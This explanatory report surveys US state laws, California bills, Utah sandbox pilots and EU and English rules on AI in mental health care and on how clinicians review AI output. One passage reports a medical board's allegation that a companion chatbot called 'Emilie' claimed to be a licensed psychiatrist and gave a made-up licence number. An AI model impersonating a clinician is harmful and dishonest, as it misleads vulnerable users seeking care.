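Most of the people with OCD in those interviews wanted a clinician to make the final decisions, and several American states now require something similar by law. Their requirements differ. In Colorado, the clinician must take part while the AI talks to the client. In California, from January 2027, employers must take reasonable steps to ensure clinicians can use their own judgement. Elsewhere, the clinician may only have to approve what the AI wrote, and a service can often meet that requirement with a signature, even if the clinician had no time to read the draft, couldn't see the patient's record or risked losing their job by refusing.

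### What the states forbid

Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) lists five states that banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont), after Illinois and Nevada restricted them in 2025. Under the National Law Review's narrower reading, the Colorado and Tennessee laws bar companies from presenting an AI as a therapist but still let them offer the chatbot.

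The laws also differ on how far a therapist may rely on AI in her own work.

| State | Chatbots that offer therapy | AI in a therapist's treatment decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Companies may not offer them | Therapists may generally use AI only for administrative work |
| Rhode Island | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may not determine recommendations or treatment plans, with limited exceptions |
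| Illinois | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may draft plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, but may not detect emotions or mental states |
| Maine | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may draft plans if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Colorado | Companies may not present AI as a therapist | AI may draft plans if the therapist reviews and approves them |

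Utah expressly allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, but users who receive this disclosure still have no clinician.

Illinois bans AI from detecting emotions, even with a therapist's approval. This could be a problem for safety software, which has to detect despair. Szoke and colleagues, in a paper quoted by the Medical Board of California (2026), describe related uncertainty about whether AI session summaries, psychoeducation and risk flags count as therapeutic communication. A cautious service might switch off its risk flags, which would make clients less safe.

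### A therapist in the conversation

Colorado's HB 26-1195, in force since 12 August 2026, has the most demanding rule for conversations. According to Sheppard's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders In Regulating The Use Of AI* (2026), AI may take part in therapeutic communication only if the therapist, the client and the AI are all interacting in real time. The therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts, review the output of AI that does her paperwork, and get written consent before AI records a session.

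In the earlier example, a woman wrote to an AI coach late at night about two extra tablets. If the coach's reply counted as therapeutic communication, her therapist would have to be in the conversation and could ask about the tablets herself. But the coach would save the therapist little work if she had to be awake and online, so in practice the rule prevents AI from delivering therapy overnight.

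The law doesn't prevent an AI from talking to a client. It excludes wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat a mental disorder, if they state clearly that they are no substitute for clinical care. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to describe their chatbots as wellness tools. A client who has taken too many tablets may tell a wellness tool as readily as a therapy chatbot, and the exclusion means no therapist has to be there.

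A therapist who joins three AI conversations at once could meet a requirement to be present in real time and still miss a client's mention of tablets. The requirement is most likely to protect clients if services also limit how many conversations each therapist follows at once.

Starting in January 2027, Colorado will also bar health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. This may discourage companies more than the threat of a complaint to a licensing board.

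### The dispute over routine sign-off

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 903, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, AI could not do any of the following without "review and approval by a licensed professional":

- make therapeutic decisions
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans
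- detect emotions or mental states
- decide how urgently a person needs therapy, or what kind
- talk to patients therapeutically, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the tool for that use and it met federal privacy rules

Software could still give patients a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a clinician, but it could not use the score to choose their care. For example, a patient could complete the PHQ-9 at midnight and score 7, but a clinician would have to approve sending her to a self-help course.

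An earlier version of the bill, from June, banned AI triage and emotion detection outright, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). In July the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, agreed to allow both with a clinician's approval. The change gave services more freedom, but it also made the protection depend on the quality of clinicians' reviews.

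The California Psychological Association and the state's association of marriage and family therapists, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that AI can't reliably pick up the subtle cues clinicians learn to notice. They wanted a human in the loop whom a licensing board could hold accountable. In a California Senate press release, Ben Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers called the bill's requirement "meaningful human oversight". Eichert also told the Los Angeles Times that providers had adopted AI fastest in intake and triage, which is why the bill covered those areas.

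The state's hospital and medical associations replied that existing licensing laws already forbid AI to practise psychotherapy. Their main practical objection was that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. Newsom largely agreed. He objected to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval" and, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), thought the bill's broad definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which regulates many of the state's therapists, took a position of "support if amended" on the July version, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

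The amount of work the bill would have created depends on what counts as review. Suppose a clinic screens 500 people a week and 400 have low scores. Spending three minutes on each low score would take a clinician 20 hours a week, about half a full-time job. Clicking "approve" after ten seconds would take her just over an hour in total, but she would rarely notice anything the software missed. Opponents were right that careful review of every routine result would be expensive. But the bill didn't define review, so a clinic could have argued that ten seconds was enough, and supporters had no guarantee that clinicians would check results carefully.

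The bill also counted psychological trainees, counselling trainees and social work interns as licensed professionals. Someone who still needed a supervisor to check their own assessments could therefore have signed off the AI's assessments.

SB 903 would have assigned responsibility more carefully. Employers would have been responsible for lawfully deploying any AI tool they required or authorised, and clinicians could not have been disciplined under the bill for faults in required software that they couldn't control. This would have partly answered the objection that clinicians are blamed for systems they don't control. But the protection covered the software's features, and a quota of 200 drafts a shift isn't clearly one. It also applied only to enforcement of the bill, not to patients' lawsuits.

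Padilla has said he will reintroduce the legislation in the session that opens on 7 December 2026. A narrower version could replace individual approval of low scores with random checks, which would address Newsom's objection about routine screening.

### What California requires instead

On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom signed AB 1979, which covers health care in general. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have required health facilities and medical offices to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

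By July, the legislature had softened this. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires a health facility, clinic or medical office to take "reasonable steps" so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". A hospital must therefore leave its psychiatrist free to disagree with the AI, but it doesn't have to make sure she considers doing so.

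This is weaker than a duty to approve in one respect, because a psychiatrist who accepts every recommendation without thinking may still have had the ability to reject them. But the duty falls on her employer, and her ability depends on things the employer controls. If she had to approve 200 drafts in a shift, she could reasonably argue that her employer had taken that ability away, an argument she could not make under a law that only required her signature.

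AB 1979 doesn't specify how much time or information a clinician needs, so boards and courts will have to decide what counts as a reasonable step. It also sets no specific penalty for a hospital that gives reviewers too little time. The medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

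The statute bars AI from independently performing any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, and from directing unlicensed staff to perform one. The second ban means a clinic couldn't get round the first by having a receptionist read out the software's diagnosis. The statute exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders.

Two other new laws include safeguards that AB 1979 lacks. SB 503 requires developers of clinical decision support to give the organisations that use it documents about its training data, performance, intended uses and foreseeable risks. Clinicians could use these documents to learn which patients a tool works badly for, but only if their employer shares them. SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. A human must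 support the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or a supervisor's review. AB 1979 doesn't require a clinician to have other evidence before accepting a computer's diagnosis, only the ability to reject it.

### Less review as the evidence grows

Utah has gone further than other states in setting out how human review can be reduced. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily suspends some rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. According to National Law Review, an early sandbox agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers.

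The best documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In the third, physicians check a random sample. The software may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

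The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with Doctronic's software, both when it accepts a prescription renewal and when it denies one. Including denials is sensible because suddenly losing an antidepressant can also harm a patient. Either side can end the 12-month agreement at any time.

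Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter in April 2026 objecting that the state had not consulted them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years, and recommended immediate suspension. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that the software checks whether a medicine still works, and that patients must see a physician, in person or remotely, at regular intervals.

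About three months into the pilot, the state had received two monthly reports and the software was still in its first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most minor to moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to defeat the system's safeguards found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Before launch, Doctronic claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Such high agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

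### When agreement is the test

Utah announced three more clinical pilots in October 2026. Holland & Knight gives the thresholds for Nolla Health's pilot, in which software prescribes acne creams after assessing photographs of the patient's face. Physicians review every prescription at first, but by the final phase they review only a sample of at least 10%. To advance, the software must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that should always prevent a prescription.

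Fixed thresholds are better than a company's assurance that its product is ready. But a physician who sees the software's answer first may agree with it because she trusts the software. Suppose the software is wrong in 12 of 100 cases. If reviewers miss two thirds of its errors, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, they will object in only four cases. The measured agreement rate will be 96%, above the 95% threshold, even though the software is right in only 88% of cases. The state could get a more reliable figure by having some physicians decide a random sample of cases before seeing the software's answer.

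Sampling can also miss dangerous prescriptions. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 prescriptions will include about ten dangerous ones, and a 10% sample will contain about one of them. The patient may already have taken the medicine by the time it is reviewed. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, complains that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is fair, although supervisors of qualified therapists also see only part of their work. A better test is whether the state can quickly restore full review when the sample reveals a problem. Utah's office has the power to do this because it can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot.

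In March 2026, Utah signed a one-year agreement with Legion Health that lets an AI chatbot authorise refills of psychiatric medicines. These refills are harder to judge, because a man who reports that he has never felt better may be recovering from depression or becoming manic. A physician who sees only his answers to the chatbot may approve the refill, but would probably phone him if the physician could also see that he was in hospital with mania two years ago. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this problem for the Doctronic pilot, weighing the advantages of making renewals conditional on access to the patient's existing health record against the fact that clinicians often renew prescriptions without complete information.

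If the state uses physicians' agreement with the software to decide when the software needs less supervision, it should give the physicians enough information to disagree, even though clinicians sometimes work with less information than they would like.

### The chatbot that said it was a psychiatrist

Most of these laws were written for care that involves a clinician at some point. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine tested what a regulator can do when no clinician is involved by filing a complaint against Character Technologies, whose users talk to invented characters. The board alleges that a chatbot called "Emilie" claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist who had trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to conduct psychiatric assessments.

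Holland & Knight describes this as the first action by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that the platform carries disclaimers. A disclaimer seems inadequate when a user asks whether the psychiatrist is real and the chatbot gives a licence number. But the case depends largely on what the chatbot claimed to be. If the company removed the title and licence number, the user might still get the same advice without a clinician checking it.

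California forbids AI to imply that a licensed person is providing the care. Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and lets people who have suffered actual harm sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company could probably comply by having its software show a crisis number, so the law does not necessarily require a human to respond.

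In January 2026, companies settled five lawsuits that families had brought over teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises. The families alleged, among other things, that the chatbots had no clinical escalation procedure for children who expressed an intention to self-harm. Settlements give companies a financial reason to involve a human before a state requires it, though they don't establish that the allegations were true.

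### Device approval and professional codes

Under some of these state rules, federal approval of a product can replace a clinician's involvement. Colorado exempts FDA-authorised behavioural health technology that carries the required disclosure, and SB 903 would have let an FDA-cleared chatbot talk to patients without a clinician's approval. When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any. It has since chosen participants for a pilot programme for digital health devices, which the National Law Review links to certain Medicare treatments.

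This approach makes sense if the FDA tests the whole service, including what happens after an alert. If a company relied on a trial like Therabot's, in which staff read the chatbot's replies, approval should require similar supervision or new evidence that the chatbot is safe without it.

European law comes closer to listing the conditions for real review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

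A hospital probably could not meet those duties just by having a psychiatrist sign each of the chatbot's drafts. If she can't stop the chatbot, she lacks one of the powers that Article 14 describes. Neither article limits the number of drafts or sets a minimum time for each, so an inspector would still have to judge whether 200 a shift was too many. Some mental health chatbots will not count as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

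England's clinical safety standards for health software are more practical. The manufacturer follows DCB0129, and the health organisation that uses the software follows DCB0160. Each must identify what could go wrong, record how it will reduce the risk, and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. A GP practice that uses AI summaries could list "a member of staff saves the uncorrected version" as a hazard, and then change the software or the procedure. This approach treats the reviewer as a part of the system that can fail, which fits the evidence better than assuming that her approval makes the output safe.

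Professional codes apply mainly to clinicians. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI for health service psychologists tells them to use AI to support their judgement rather than replace it, and holds them responsible for their final decisions. This gives a psychologist good grounds to refuse to approve drafts she doesn't have time to read, but it can't oblige her employer to give her fewer, because the code doesn't bind the company.

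### Following the AI, or overruling it

Licensing boards can discipline a clinician, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue. In a negligence case, she generally has to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and caused her harm. The clinician cannot defend a decision merely by showing that software recommended it.

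Suppose a psychologist approves the draft reply about screens at bedtime, and the woman later takes an overdose. A court would consider whether a competent psychologist would have asked about the tablets after reading her message. If so, approving the draft was probably careless, even if the software had marked it as low risk. The woman's lawyers would also have to show that asking would probably have prevented the overdose.

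The same standard applies if a clinician overrules the AI. If the software warns of a dangerous interaction between two drugs and a psychiatrist prescribes both anyway, the disagreement alone doesn't make her negligent. She may have checked the doses, arranged blood tests and decided that the benefit was worth the risk. If she dismissed the warning without reading it, her decision would be much harder to defend. A short note of her reasons would help, because the court will judge what she knew and did at the time.

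Utah's sandbox agreements suspend some licensing enforcement, but Holland & Knight points out that they don't change the standard of care or protect anyone from a malpractice claim. Doctronic's draft agreement leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy from the company.

Several parties may share the fault, and a software company can try to pass its share to the clinician. It might admit that its software produced a dangerous draft but argue that the clinician's failure to stop it was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the company's mistake and the harm. This argument sounds more plausible the more firmly a law or contract makes the clinician the final check.

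According to CalMatters, existing California law already stops developers and users of AI from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575, another bill that Newsom vetoed, would also have stopped companies that develop, modify, select or deploy clinical decision support from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. Because of the veto, companies in California can still try to blame the health worker who was supposed to correct the software.

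AB 2575 would also have barred employers from punishing workers based solely on their decision to override the AI or rely on it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' (2026) description of an amended version. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care. Newsom objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards.

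Employers might also have found the test easy to avoid. A psychiatrist who reads every draft properly may finish 20 in the time her colleagues approve 200. Her employer could discipline her for low productivity without mentioning that she had rejected the AI's advice. From January 2027 she could argue that a quota requiring their pace breaches AB 1979, because it takes away her ability to exercise independent judgement. It is still unknown whether a board or court will accept that argument.
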